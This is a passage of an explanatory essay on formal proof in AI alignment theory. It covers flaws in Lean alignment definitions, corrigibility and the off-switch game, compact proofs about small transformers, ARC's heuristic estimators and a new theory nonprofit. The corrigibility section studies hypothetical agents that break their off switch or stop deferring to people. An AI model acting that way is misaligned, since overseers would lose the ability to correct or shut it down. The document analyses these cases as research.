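The paper's account of the main proof is also incomplete. Its appendix describes Lean code that constructs the utility function and proves some basic properties, such as that the utilities lie between 0 and 1. But it only outlines in prose the key step, which is to show that comparing average utilities reproduces the agent's preferences.

### What counts as aligned

Li wants to use the theorem as a foundation for AI alignment. If "aligned" had a precise definition, people could prove that a system meets it and derive consequences that hold for every aligned system. His definition allows human preferences to be inconsistent but requires the AI's preferences to satisfy the four conditions. The AI should also defer to clear human preferences, avoid catastrophes, and have a utility function that represents its preferences.

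With the names shortened, the two conditions about people and catastrophes look like this:

```lean
structure Aligned {L : Type} (pref human : L → L → Prop)
    (risky : L → Prop) : Prop where
  deference : ∀ p q, (∀ r, human p r → human q r) → pref p q
  safety : ∀ p, risky p → ∃ q, pref q p
```

Here `pref` is the AI's ranking, `human` is the human one, and `risky p` means that lottery p has some chance of a catastrophe.

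The deference condition is backwards. If q beats everything p beats, then q is at least as good as p by human standards, but the condition concludes that the AI ranks p at least as high as q. The paper's prose describes the correct direction. The safety condition always holds, because it requires only that some lottery q be at least as good as the risky one by the AI's ranking, and the risky lottery is at least as good as itself.

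An AI that ranks everything in exactly the opposite order to people therefore passes both tests:

```lean
example {L : Type} (human : L → L → Prop) (risky : L → Prop)
    (refl : ∀ p, human p p) :
    Aligned (fun p q => human q p) human risky :=
  ⟨fun p q h => h p (refl p), fun p _ => ⟨p, refl p⟩⟩
```

Under the conditions as printed, an AI counts as aligned if and only if it is indifferent between all lotteries. An AI that strictly prefers a cure to a plague, as people do, would fail the deference test. Repairing continuity alone wouldn't help, because if human preferences satisfy the repaired conditions, so does the reverse ranking, in which every utility has its sign flipped.

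The deference condition is easy to fix by reversing it, but the safety condition is harder. The obvious change, requiring a lottery that the AI strictly prefers to the risky one, ensures only that no catastrophe is among a utility maximizer's favourite outcomes. A catastrophe could still be its second choice, and it would bring one about whenever its favourite wasn't available.

The listings also contain no theorem that goes beyond what the definition already assumes. The condition that the utility function represents the preferences is another field, so anyone who claims that an AI is aligned has to prove this condition for that AI. A later listing defines a safe exploration policy, which is a rule for trying new actions without taking unsafe ones. Its only lemma is that the policy's preferences are rational, and the proof returns a field that already assumes this.

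For AI systems that learn what people want from examples, Li assumes as an axiom that if a dataset isn't empty and doesn't directly contradict itself, any reward model that fits it has complete and transitive preferences. The axiom is false because Li's code lets a user replace the reward model's usual comparison of average utilities with any other relation. For example, if the dataset has one comparison and the relation holds only for that pair, the model fits the data, but its preferences aren't complete, since it doesn't even rank a lottery as equal to itself. The axiom therefore makes it possible to prove 1 = 0. If users couldn't replace the comparison, no axiom would be needed, because averages can always be ranked.

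The last example is supposed to calculate a person's utilities for technology stocks. A comment in the code lists the output as 0.85 for Apple and 0.72 for Microsoft, but the function that should produce these values is a placeholder that always returns 0.

### An impossibility argument without a finished check

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that making machine learning perfectly safe is logically impossible. People use machine learning because they can't write down every rule for acting in the real world. To teach a system a safety rule, they need examples that cover the whole rule, but to produce those examples they would already have to know the whole rule. Yao supports this argument with five groups of mathematical results. In one, Yao concludes that safe policies take up zero volume among all possible policies, and in another that checking a policy's safety is coNP-complete,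 so no known method is fast in every case.

The June 2025 version describes a Lean verification of the core theorems as "currently in progress", so it offers only proofs on paper. At least one of those proofs would have caused problems in the verification. Yao defines alignment error as the share of inputs on which an AI does any harm, and a catastrophe as harm above some threshold. The theorem in question is that as AI becomes more capable, the alignment error that society can accept falls to zero. Its stated assumptions are that society accepts a lower probability of catastrophe as capability rises, and that more alignment error never makes catastrophe less likely.

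These assumptions don't prove that the required alignment error approaches zero. The accepted probability of catastrophe could keep falling from 2% towards 1% and never go lower, though the proof sketch adds that it falls to zero. Even if it does, the required error might not. An assistant that is slightly rude in 1% of its replies and never does anything worse has an alignment error of 1% but no chance of causing a catastrophe. If small errors are all like this, society can demand any level of protection from catastrophe and still accept an error of 1%. To prove the theorem in Lean, Yao would have had to assume that every positive error carries some risk of catastrophe. One of the paper's core assumptions is that the required error approaches zero for highly capable systems, but that assumes the theorem's conclusion.

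Even flawless Lean proofs would not settle the larger argument. Zero volume is an obstacle only to picking policies at random, since a line on a sheet of paper has zero area but is easy to draw. A coNP-complete problem can have many easy cases. Image classifiers can recognize cats they haven't seen before, so learning a rule doesn't require examples that cover all of it. The more modest claim that examples alone can't guarantee safe behaviour in every situation is much easier to defend.

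### Corrigibility: a definition still in dispute

An agent that breaks its own off switch can satisfy the one-line definition of corrigibility discussed earlier. Nate Soares and colleagues had already proposed stricter requirements in 2015. They wanted an agent that shuts down when told to, doesn't prevent people from giving that instruction, doesn't cause its own shutdown, builds only agents that behave the same way, and otherwise does its normal work.

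Much of the mathematics since then uses the off-switch game, in which an AI proposes an action and a person can allow it or switch the AI off. Suppose the AI thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. If the person knows whether the action is good or bad, waiting for approval is worth 6 on average, because the person will switch the AI off if the action is bad. The AI's uncertainty about what people want therefore gives it a reason to defer.

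*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* notes that researchers proved a result of this kind for a simple version of the game, but others soon found assumptions under which the result fails. For example, the AI's model of the person may be wrong. Suppose the AI is wrongly 99% sure that the action is good and thinks the person decides wrongly 5% of the time. It then calculates that acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting only 9.4, so it no longer defers.

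*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores instead of relying on the AI's uncertainty. In order of priority, they reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that lower scores can't make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if everything below deference can add at most 10 points, an agent that fails to defer loses more than 10.

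Nayebi proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of a game where it and the person may each know things the other doesn't. A further theorem extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. It also covers agents that learn each score with some error and plan imperfectly. Their probability of failure grows in proportion to these errors.

An agent that gave the first score absolute priority would refuse any extra risk to it, however small, whatever it gained elsewhere. This violates the utility theorem's continuity condition, so no utility function could represent the agent's preferences. The task would also almost never affect the agent's choices, because two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk. Finite weights avoid both problems, but they allow small risks. If a violation deducts 20 points, a 1% chance of one loses only 0.2 points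 on average, so the agent would accept that risk for a task worth one point. The deference score avoids this trade-off because the agent can be certain of satisfying it by waiting for approval. It is harder to see how an agent could be equally certain about its impact on the world.

The guarantee also depends on how well the scores are chosen. People can't correct an AI if they are all dead, but the theorem can't determine which score should cover "don't kill everyone". It could come under low impact, since killing everyone is about as large an impact as there is. But low impact is fourth on the list, below keeping the switch within reach, which is pointless if nobody is left to press it.

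In July 2025, Nayebi called the work the first implementable framework for corrigibility. In the November revision, Nayebi instead called it the first complete formal solution "in the off-switch game", which is a stronger claim about a narrower setting.

The philosopher Thornley instead calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to. This definition handles the broken switch well, because people can want an agent to shut down even if they have no way to tell it. But a formal version would have to specify what people want. Thornley expects a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that they lead to shutdownable behaviour, and a way to train agents to meet them. Ebadian, Hammond and colleagues study an off-switch game with several AI agents and show that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group, so a definition that covers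 only one agent may be the wrong one.

No corrigibility theorem appears to have been checked in a proof assistant. The closest result is in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models how large a penalty the law can enforce if human oversight of AI is to remain effective. Its Lean file proves 17 theorems without any axioms, not even Lean's three standard ones. But these theorems are general facts about ordered sets and repeated adjustments, and the model's inequalities about real numbers remain unchecked. The theorems support part of an argument about penalties, but they do not show whether an agent would let anyone switch it off.

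### Statistical learning theory, where the definitions are settled

Statistical learning theory studies how well a model trained on a limited sample will do on new data. One of its basic concepts is the VC dimension of a family of yes-or-no rules, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that answer yes to every number above some threshold can give a single point either label, but they can never answer yes to the lower of two points and no to the higher, so their VC dimension is 1. Researchers have used this definition for decades, so someone who formalizes it doesn't have to defend it.

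*AI4SLT* (2026), which presents one library for the field, notes that the theory draws on several branches of mathematics and that Lean lacked many of the tools needed to formalize it. Even so, AI agents have made quick progress. *From Agents to Axioms* describes another library, FormalSLT, with 45 Lean modules, 412 theorems and lemmas, and about 20,000 lines of code. It covers VC dimension and several other standard ways of bounding a model's error on new data. The project contributes a rule for deciding which machine-written edits to accept, and claims no new theorems.

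Each agent works on a theorem in its own copy of the project and submits its edit as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it enters the shared code. FormalSLT treats every agent's edit as untrusted. The whole library must still compile with the edit included, and the edit must pass "proof-hygiene" checks, which presumably look for leftovers such as `sorry`. An automatic audit then runs `#print axioms`, and a failure blocks the edit. The main theorems in the accepted library use only Lean's three standard axioms. In a run of just under 62 hours in May 2026, agents opened 67 pull requests, of which 60 went into the library and 7 were closed or replaced.

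*Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) uses a similar audit, in which a file prints the axioms behind each main theorem on every build. This kind of audit would have caught any theorem that relied on Li's false axiom about reward learning, but it would have missed his continuity condition, his reversed deference condition and his empty safety condition.

The same gap exists in statistics. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) warns that a project can still compile, with no `sorry` and no extra axioms, after an edit changes what a theorem assumes or what a definition means. Its checks therefore compare the hypotheses of each main theorem, by name and number, with a written list based on a reference book. People and language models then judge line by line whether the list matches the book, which isn't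 yet possible for corrigibility because it has no reference book.

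## Claims about neural networks for which short proofs may not exist

Statistical learning theory bounds the error of every rule in a family at once. Someone deciding whether to release an AI system usually wants to know something about one particular network, such as whether fewer than one request in a billion will lead it to write code with a hidden flaw. Once "request" and "hidden flaw" have exact definitions, the answer is a mathematical claim about the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine its output. Researchers have proved claims of this kind, but only for very small networks.

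### Proving how accurate a small network is

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, simpler versions of the networks behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of inputs.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so one way to prove this figure is to run the network on all of them. That takes about 2⁴⁷, or 140 trillion, arithmetic operations. The same method would be infeasible for a language model, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts has about 4,700 digits.

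A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. Gross and colleagues analyzed the networks and found that they all use the same method. Each network forms a weighted average of the four inputs, in which raising an input by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. It then outputs the number that dominates the average. Given 5, 40, 12 and 30, it puts nearly all the weight on 40.

Because the network averages, its answers on simple inputs can guarantee its answer on a more complicated one. For example, a proof can cover the input 5, 40, 12, 30 by checking inputs made up only of 40, 30 and 5, and those made up only of 40, 30 and 12. Such a proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every input, and still establishes an accuracy of at least 95.31%. Any input for which the argument fails is counted as an error, even if the network gets it right.

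Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of them.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Bound parts separately, without a correction for mismatched worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
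| Bound parts separately, with a cheaper approximation of the weighting | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The correction for mismatched worst cases addresses a problem with any proof that treats a network part by part. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to a score when the largest number is even, another part subtracts 10 when it is even, and both add nothing when it is odd. Together they always contribute 0. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately has to allow for −10, because it combines an odd number in the first part with an even number in the second. Gross and colleagues knew which parts varied with which inputs, so they could avoid much of this mismatch, which doubled the accuracy they could prove with about the same amount of computation.

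Noise was harder to deal with. A trained network's weights contain many small irregularities with no apparent purpose, and in practice these mostly cancel out. If a hundred of them each push a score up or down by 1 at random, the total is typically around 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows that they can't all push the same way. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of a network's matrices separately, each simplification introduced only a small error. But the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error, so the resulting bound was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

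Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that do clock arithmetic and contain MLPs, a standard kind of layer that the first networks lacked. It aims for bounds that take time proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, rather than their product. With a million weights and 10,000 inputs, that would be about a million steps instead of ten billion. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers now have useful bounds for clock arithmetic and some related algebraic operations. It describes the main bottleneck for larger models as the difficulty of writing the proofs, which people have so far done by hand. One proposed solution is to start from a crosscoder, a separate network trained to break the original network's internal activity into features.

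### A cheaper search for a proof of the same length

AI could well remove that bottleneck, since it can now write long Lean proofs for a few dollars per lemma. The noise problem is different because the length of a statement's shortest proof depends on the statement and the rules of proof, not on how quickly proofs can be written. If every proof that a language model is safe had to treat its possible prompts one by one, nobody could write or check such a proof, however little each line cost.

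There are reasons to expect that some true claims about neural networks have no short proof, or no proof at all. But a failed search for a short proof doesn't show that none exists. AI can find short proofs that people have missed, so the shortest known proof about a network may be much longer than necessary.

Christiano and colleagues give an example of a claim that may have no proof. Suppose a complicated function f assigns 0 or 1 to each whole number, with no pattern and no bias towards either. The claim is that for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1s. If the values were coin tosses, the chance of the claim failing for even one N would be less than one in 10²⁷. The claim is therefore almost certainly true, but a proof would need some regularity in f. If f has none, the claim is true and unprovable. A claim about finitely many inputs always has a proof, because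 one can check every input, so the only question is how long the shortest proof is.

There can also be a short proof that nobody can find. Cryptographers think it is possible to obfuscate a program, which means scrambling its code so that it reveals nothing beyond what the program does. Suppose someone writes a simple program that always outputs 1 and then obfuscates it. They can give a short proof that the scrambled version always outputs 1 by showing the original and how they scrambled it. Christiano and colleagues point out that anyone else would have to undo the scrambling to find an efficient proof. If the cryptography is sound, an AI system couldn't do that either. Ordinary training doesn't involve deliberately scrambling a network's weights, but it isn't designed to make them easy to reason about.

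### Working out an estimate

To get an answer in these cases, Christiano and colleagues propose a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a claim or a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Lean's kernel, by contrast, only accepts or rejects a proof. The estimator would start with a default answer and revise it with each new argument. The default comes from the presumption of independence, which treats events as unrelated until someone points out a connection. The twin prime estimate relies on the same rule.

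The following circuit produces the same numbers as an example in their paper. It has three input bits, x, y and z, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

- a is 1 if x or y is 1.
- b is 1 if exactly one of x and z is 1.
- c is 1 if y or z is 1.
- d is 1 if a and b are both 1.
- e is 1 if b and c are both 1.
- The output is 1 if exactly one of d and e is 1.

The probabilities that a, b and c are 1 are 3/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Multiplying gives 3/8 for both d and e. The output is 1 when exactly one of d and e is 1. If they were independent, this would happen with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 47%.

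Now somebody points out that d and e both depend on b. When b is 0, so are d and e, and the output is 0. When b is 1, d equals a and e equals c. If we treat a and c as independent in that case, exactly one of them is 1 with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. Since b is 1 half the time, the estimate falls to half of that, or about 19%.

A second observation raises the estimate again. When b is 1, either x or z is 1, so a and c can't both be 0. Since each is 0 a quarter of the time, they differ half the time. The estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. This is exactly right, because two of the eight possible inputs, 100 and 001, produce an output of 1.

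Trying all eight inputs would have been quicker, but the same reasoning works on circuits that are far too large for that. SHA-256, a standard function in cryptography, turns any input into 256 bits that look random. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs, and each has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing 256 zeros. Under the presumption of independence, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Random sampling would be useless for estimating this, because it would take around 2²⁵⁶ samples to expect one success.

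### What an estimator would have to get right

Nobody has yet written a general estimator that behaves sensibly. Christiano and colleagues list six properties one should have, and they knew of no estimator with all six. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, its estimates should be consistent with anything that has a proof, and irrelevant arguments shouldn't change them.

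Christiano and colleagues' own best attempt keeps track of the correlations identified in an argument and treats the others as zero, which can produce impossible answers. Suppose five quantities each have variance 1, and neighbours have a covariance of 0.9. If the covariances that nobody has calculated count as zero, the variance of the first minus the second, plus the third, minus the fourth, plus the fifth is 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2, but a variance can't be negative. A better guess is that covariance shrinks with distance, to 0.81 for quantities two apart, 0.729 for three apart and so on, which gives a variance of about 1. They could make this correction for chains like this one but not in general.

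*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) also requires that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. If it predicts that the next argument will raise its estimate by 5 on average, it should raise the estimate by 5 now.

Even a well-behaved estimator would sometimes be badly wrong. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the presumption of independence correctly suggests that solutions are unlikely for each power above 3. For cubes, it predicts infinitely many solutions with probability 1, although there are none. The prediction fails because an algebraic identity would generate other solutions from any given one, so solutions don't occur independently. Mathematicians knew this identity centuries before Wiles's proof, but it is hard to notice.

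Heuristic arguments can mislead even when they contain no mistakes, which is a more awkward problem for AI safety. Suppose a hundred values are each 1 or −1, and half are positive, so they add up to 0. An estimator that knows only that each value is 1 or −1 also estimates the sum as 0. If an AI system then truthfully reveals the fifty positive values and nothing else, the estimate rises to 50.

An opponent who reveals values on the other side doesn't always fix this. Suppose 100 of 300 values are 2 and the other 200 are −1, so the total is again 0. Two debaters take turns, one revealing 2s and the other −1s, and after 100 turns each the estimate is 100. Christiano and colleagues describe infinite sums in which the same imbalance makes the estimate go to infinity.

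People can trust a proof that Lean accepts no matter who wrote it, but the reliability of a heuristic argument depends on how it was selected. Training a model to produce arguments that change an estimator's output could therefore reward misleading selections. Christiano and colleagues think the problem may be limited to badly behaved quantities like these sums, but say it would call their whole project into question if it affected all quantities.

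### The no-coincidence conjecture

Estimators also depend on failed estimates having an explanation that can be found. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

In February 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote their paper, turned this into a formal conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture is about circuits that take 3n bits, return 3n bits, and are reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

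For n = 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, which is that it turns ten final zeros into ten ones.

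The conjecture says that there is a fast program V, which receives a circuit and a piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

Here "fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the time and length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

If the 99% were 100%, so that V never accepted a circuit that lacks the property, the advice would be a proof. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, an open question in complexity theory. Most experts expect that NP ≠ coNP, which would mean that in any fixed proof system whose proofs a computer can check quickly, some circuits have the property but no short proof of it. The weaker conjecture allows V to make mistakes. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles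 the rest has the property with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, so it will probably also accept some that don't. V's acceptance would therefore mean that the property is plausible, given the structure described in the advice.

ARC had to revise the conjecture before publishing it. In the first version, the coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 for every input. But the verifier V could have met both conditions by trying a few random inputs and ignoring the advice, so proving that version would not have shown that such a coincidence happens for a reason.

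If the conjecture is true, a suitable V would check heuristic arguments much as Lean's kernel checks proofs. Its truth would also support ARC's broader hope that the behavior of neural networks can be explained. A trained network predicts text far better than one with random weights, which counts as an outrageous coincidence until someone explains it. People need not be able to understand the explanations ARC wants, but a computer should be able to use them to estimate how often a network will fail or to notice when it gets a good result in an abnormal way. ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it might stop believing such explanations exist and change direction.

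Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the computational no-coincidence conjecture. *refuting NCP*, a set of notes by a sceptic, gives arguments against some other versions, but a later remark says they "don't count". The sceptic expects the principle to hold for many systems for dull reasons, but not in general. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. Eric Neyman, one of Christiano's co-authors, says that the small circuits that had the property in ARC's experiments also had very obvious structure. This is encouraging, but structure is easiest to see in small circuits.

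ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having the property by pure luck. The principle does allow for ordinary luck. Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that if there are 1,024 possibilities, so that specifying one takes 10 bits, and each has a 1% chance of coming true, about 10 should come true for no reason.

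### From random networks to trained ones

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) took up a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding neural network outputs. Sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model fails once in a trillion requests, a million tests will almost certainly find nothing. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a network's internals had already beaten naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

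The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the methods it wants "mechanistic", which roughly means that they never assume unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, illustrates this with the problem of finding the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

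Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the numbers, and 600 score 1. Sampling uses the sample average, 0.2, as the estimate for all billion or so. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated. The checked numbers add 200 to the total and the rest are still presumed to add nothing, so its estimate is 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002. Mathematicians have proved that the presumption of balance is a good one for these numbers. For a quantity with an unnoticed bias, the mechanistic estimate would be far too close to zero until someone pointed the bias out, while sampling would detect it at once.

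One of ARC's main successes is an algorithm that estimates a network's average output when its inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. It computes the means, variances and more complicated correlations of each layer from those of the layer before, starting with the known distribution of the inputs. For MLPs with random weights, it reaches a given average error with less computation than sampling.

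*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes using neural networks in place of reversible circuits. Recognizing a coincidence requires knowing what a network with random weights would do. The paper proves that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when their activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer, averages to zero when its inputs follow a bell curve. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, fails this condition because its average is about 0.4, but it meets the condition if that average is subtracted from its output.

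Random networks are the easy case because their weights have no learned structure. An estimator for a trained network would need advice about the structure that training produced. ARC's researcher says that the team doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". A finished network's structure might also be too obfuscated for anyone to recover, so ARC plans to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms, much as someone who obfuscates a program can keep the original.

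### What this leaves to proof

Most of the claims that matter for the safety of large trained networks rest on heuristic argument. They include how often a model fails on realistic requests, whether rare failures share a cause, and whether the small errors in an analysis of its weights cancel out. Testing can provide evidence about the failure rate if failures are common enough to show up. Short proofs of such claims may still exist for some networks, especially those deliberately trained to be easy to analyse, but nobody has one for anything close to a modern language model.

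Formal proof can still establish facts about the methods. The proofs by Gross and colleagues already have two parts. One is a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a theorem that this number never exceeds the accuracy of any network of the same design:

```lean
theorem bound_sound (M : Model) : bound M ≤ accuracy M
```

The theorem is ordinary mathematics, and someone only has to prove it once. AI systems are well suited to formalizing it, including the tedious details of how a computer's rounding differs from exact arithmetic. The computation has to run again for each network, and it is the part that becomes unmanageably long. Running it in Lean's kernel would give the strongest guarantee but would be slow. Compiled code would be faster, but readers would also have to trust the compiler.

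Similar theorems could make heuristic estimators more trustworthy. One could prove that an estimator never returns a negative variance, that it properly accounts for anything with a proof, or that its average error over random networks stays below some limit. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), examines two of the desired properties, linearity and respect for proofs, for estimators that work on circuits. One could also prove that no efficient estimator has every property on a given list, which would save people from looking for one. These statements are about a method, so proving them doesn't require checking a network's possible inputs.

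But a small average error over random networks doesn't imply a small error for a particular trained network. Training produces very unusual weights, and the estimate for them can be far off if nobody has noticed what makes them unusual.

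## Whether cheaper proofs change the balance in alignment theory

When a claim in alignment theory has a short proof, AI systems can now often find it and write it in Lean for a few hundred dollars. But a useful theoretical result also requires someone to choose the definitions, find a conjecture worth proving, check that the formal statement matches the intended claim, understand the proof, and judge whether its assumptions hold for real AI systems. Most of these tasks have become only partly cheaper, if at all.

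### What has become cheaper

Proving has become cheaper. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the Fields medallist Terence Tao (2026) describes the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems whose solutions they know but have never posted online. Four AI systems attempted ten such problems, and experts refereed the results. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that needed no more than minor revisions. Each problem required tens to hundreds of dollars of computing. These models were already publicly available in May 2026, so the figures probably understate what AI can do now.

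Conjectures have also become easy to produce, though good ones are still hard to find. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao says people can now generate thousands of theories about a single scientific problem, but then have to verify and evaluate them. In a few minutes, a language model can list a hundred properties that an aligned agent might have, but picking one whose proof would reassure anybody still takes someone who knows the subject.

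Checking that a formal statement matches the original is partly new work, since an ordinary paper has no Lean version to check.

Understanding a proof may have become harder. Tao finds the spelling and grammar of AI-written mathematics close to flawless, but says it often explains trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. He also thinks a proof can be too slick. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. A paper may also fail to explain the Lean proof that comes with it. According to The Indian Express, one preprint argues that the formal proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper.

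AI has also made experiments easier to run, which helps researchers judge assumptions. But somebody still has to decide how far the results from today's models apply to more capable ones.

Tao divides problem-solving into five stages: producing a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. He expects that as proofs become easier to produce, they will accumulate faster than the slower stages can handle them. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points out that all five stages begin after somebody has made a claim. Much of the difficulty in alignment theory comes before there is a claim to prove.

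### A made-up budget

Suppose two research projects each take 100 working days, a number chosen only for illustration. In the first, researchers are still arguing about the definitions, as they are with corrigibility. In the second, the definitions are short and settled but the proof is hard, as it was for natural latents.

| Part of the work | Unsettled definitions | Settled definitions |
|---|---|---|
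| Choosing definitions | 40 | 5 |
| Finding a conjecture | 15 | 5 |
| Proving it | 10 | 70 |
| Checking the statement | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding the proof | 10 | 10 |
| Judging the assumptions | 20 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** |
| Total if proving takes a tenth of the time | 91 | 37 |
| Total if understanding the proof also takes twice as long | 101 | 47 |

Faster proving saves 9 days on the first project and 63 on the second. Even if proving took no time, the first project would still take 90 days. If the machine's proof is twice as hard to understand as one a person would have written, the first project takes slightly longer than it did before AI.

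The researchers could skip the step of understanding the proof, as Lorell mostly did with natural latents. This would shorten the first project to 81 days and the second to 27. Whether they can do without that understanding depends on what they want the theorem for.

Much of the disagreement about formal proof in alignment is about which column is more typical. The budget also doesn't account for the possibility that making proofs easier makes the other parts easier too, which matters a great deal for the first project.

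### The bet on theory

The largest investment in theory so far is in Resolution, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving and others founded in 2026. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has promised Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Arranging the funding took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

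Resolution's founders argue that theory makes it safer to automate research, not that it is easier than experiment. AI systems can produce far more ideas than people can evaluate, so researchers need ways to discard the bad ones, and a proof is a strict test. In their words, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Tao has made a similar point about mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, he thinks people can profitably use automation roughly in proportion to how strict their verification is.

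Theory is most useful alongside experiments, because each can catch mistakes that the other misses. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 alignment methods, of which 10 would work. An experiment passes all 10 good methods but also a tenth of the 990 bad ones, which leaves 109 for people to examine. If a theoretical check is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, using both leaves about 20, half of them good. But if the theory and the experiment rest on the same wrong assumption, the second check may remove hardly any of the bad methods that passed the first.

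The founders write that "our theories and proofs will be toy", so even after a formal proof, another experiment could still add confidence. They hope to prove that, under certain assumptions about training, a training method would produce safe behaviour given enough time and data. They don't aim to prove that any neural network is safe, but they hope to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can.

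A toy theorem can still be useful, especially a negative one, because a single counterexample refutes a claim about all agents, however simple the agent in it. A positive theorem about a simple agent is much weaker evidence about complicated agents.

Resolution is also a bet mainly on theory and only partly on formal proof. Its founders want AI systems to do informal mathematics at a high level, and they expect early work to look more like ordinary programming with AI agents than like the recent automated solutions of famous problems. So the $160 million is evidence that funders expect AI to speed up alignment theory, but it is little evidence of how much of that theory anyone will write in Lean.

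### If definitions are the bottleneck

Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, the mathematician's grant proposal mentioned earlier, makes one of the best arguments against expecting much from easier proofs. It says that theoretical AI safety currently has more trouble coming up with good definitions and conjectures than with proofs. Researchers would like to prove that an AI system is safe, but they lack a good mathematical definition of "safe". Resolution's founders nearly agree, suggesting that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

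The history of algebra offers an example of concepts mattering more than a proof. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then developed the concepts that explain which equations such formulas can solve. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's concepts transformed algebra.

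AI's success in mathematics also depends on concepts that people have already worked out. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao credits that success to mature theories and textbooks. Alignment theory has no textbook definition of an agent, let alone a safe agent. AI systems may therefore do much worse at the parts of alignment theory that aren't already ordinary mathematics.

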